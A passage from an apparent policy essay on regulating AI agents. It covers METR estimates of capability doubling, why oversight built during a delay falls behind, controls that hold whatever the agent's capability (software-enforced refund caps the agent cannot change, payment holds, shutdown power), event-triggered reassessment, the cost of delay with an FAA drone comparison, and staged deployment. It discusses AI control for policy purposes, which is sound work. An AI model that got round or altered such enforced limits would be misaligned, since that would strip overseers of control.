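METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counting how long each task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, task length would quadruple during a 14-month delay. An insurer that designed its checks around one-hour tasks would be checking four-hour tasks when routine use began. If the time needed for a proper check grew in proportion, it would rise from 12 minutes to 48.

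More recent progress has been faster. In January 2026 METR estimated that task length had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that rate, it would grow almost tenfold in 14 months. That estimate is nearly a year old, and METR's finding in October that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that the doubling time could now be shorter. Task length is only one measure of capability, and a longer task is not always more dangerous, but the agents at the end of a delay will be able to do much more than those at the start.

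The problem is worse for oversight that takes three years to build. Even at the older seven-month doubling time, task length would grow about 35-fold in that period, so the designers would have to plan for systems they could not yet test.

A good partial reply is that some controls depend much less on how capable the agent is. A $1,000 limit on refunds works for both weak and strong agents, provided separate software enforces it and the agent cannot change that software. The same is true of a 24-hour hold on payments and a power to shut the system down. Human review of the agent's reasoning probably becomes outdated soonest. A regulator that expects rapid progress should therefore shift effort from reading logs to setting such limits.

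Regulators can also approve one version of a system and require a new review before anyone replaces it. The oversight then still applies to the system in use, but a hospital may be using a system several years older than the one its doctors have on their phones. Patients and doctors will reasonably ask why, and the regulator will face pressure to approve updates with less evidence.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tying reassessment to events instead of the calendar. They argue that annual assessments will be too slow if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s. One trigger they suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its research led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter between February and August 2026. That measure differs from the suggested trigger, but an assessment held every January would not have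 recorded the rise until 2027. Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that much of the preparation they describe could come too late if the shortest forecasts are right.

### What waiting costs

Delay also keeps useful things from people, and a blanket preference for it doesn't account for how much harm the oversight would prevent. Suppose a medical AI system would prevent 100 deaths a year, and regulators hold it back for three years while they build oversight. During that time, 300 people die whom the system would have saved. The delay would still save lives overall if the oversight cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people by more than three percentage points. It would not be justified if the worst likely outcome were a few bad prescriptions.

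According to Ravich (2018) in *Grounding Innovation*, the FAA's late rules also held back drone businesses that obeyed the law, while less scrupulous operators flew anyway and made money. Ravich favoured letting companies fly drones commercially without prior permission and punishing careless operators afterwards. Ravich was general counsel of PrecisionHawk, a farm-drone company, when it obtained one of the first civil drone authorisations, and so had seen the wait from the industry's side.

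The complaint is persuasive for small drones flown within sight. The remedy is less convincing, because the authorities can punish careless operators only if they can find them, and police had little practical use of Remote ID until about 2026. Stanley reports hearing from police and security officials that they can resolve nearly all illegal flights by finding the pilots and talking to them. That suggests most offenders are harmless, but it also means police had to identify them first. Punishment afterwards works even less well for an AI system that could do irreversible damage the first time it seriously fails.

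Delay also deprives regulators of experience. The FAA could not learn how delivery drones behave over suburbs while it kept almost all of them away. An agency that waits for evidence before allowing any use may wait indefinitely, because much of the evidence comes from use.

Staged deployment is the best answer to both complaints. A regulator allows a small, low-risk use, watches it closely, and relaxes the limits as evidence accumulates, as Utah is doing with acne prescriptions. Some patients benefit immediately, and the state learns from their cases before it considers riskier medicines. FAA waivers were also a form of staged deployment and had many of the drawbacks of going slowly, but the FAA missed much of what it could have learned because it did not analyse its waiver reviews for lessons. Each stage needs a budget for studying the results and a decision in advance about which results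 would stop the expansion.

Staging also needs someone who can hold back the next stage. Utah can refuse to let Nolla's system prescribe anything stronger than acne treatments, and an insurer's managers can keep the refund limit at $50. In the United States, nobody outside an AI company has a comparable routine power over how the company uses a new model in its own research. The SAFE AI Act would create that power, but most of the act would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it.
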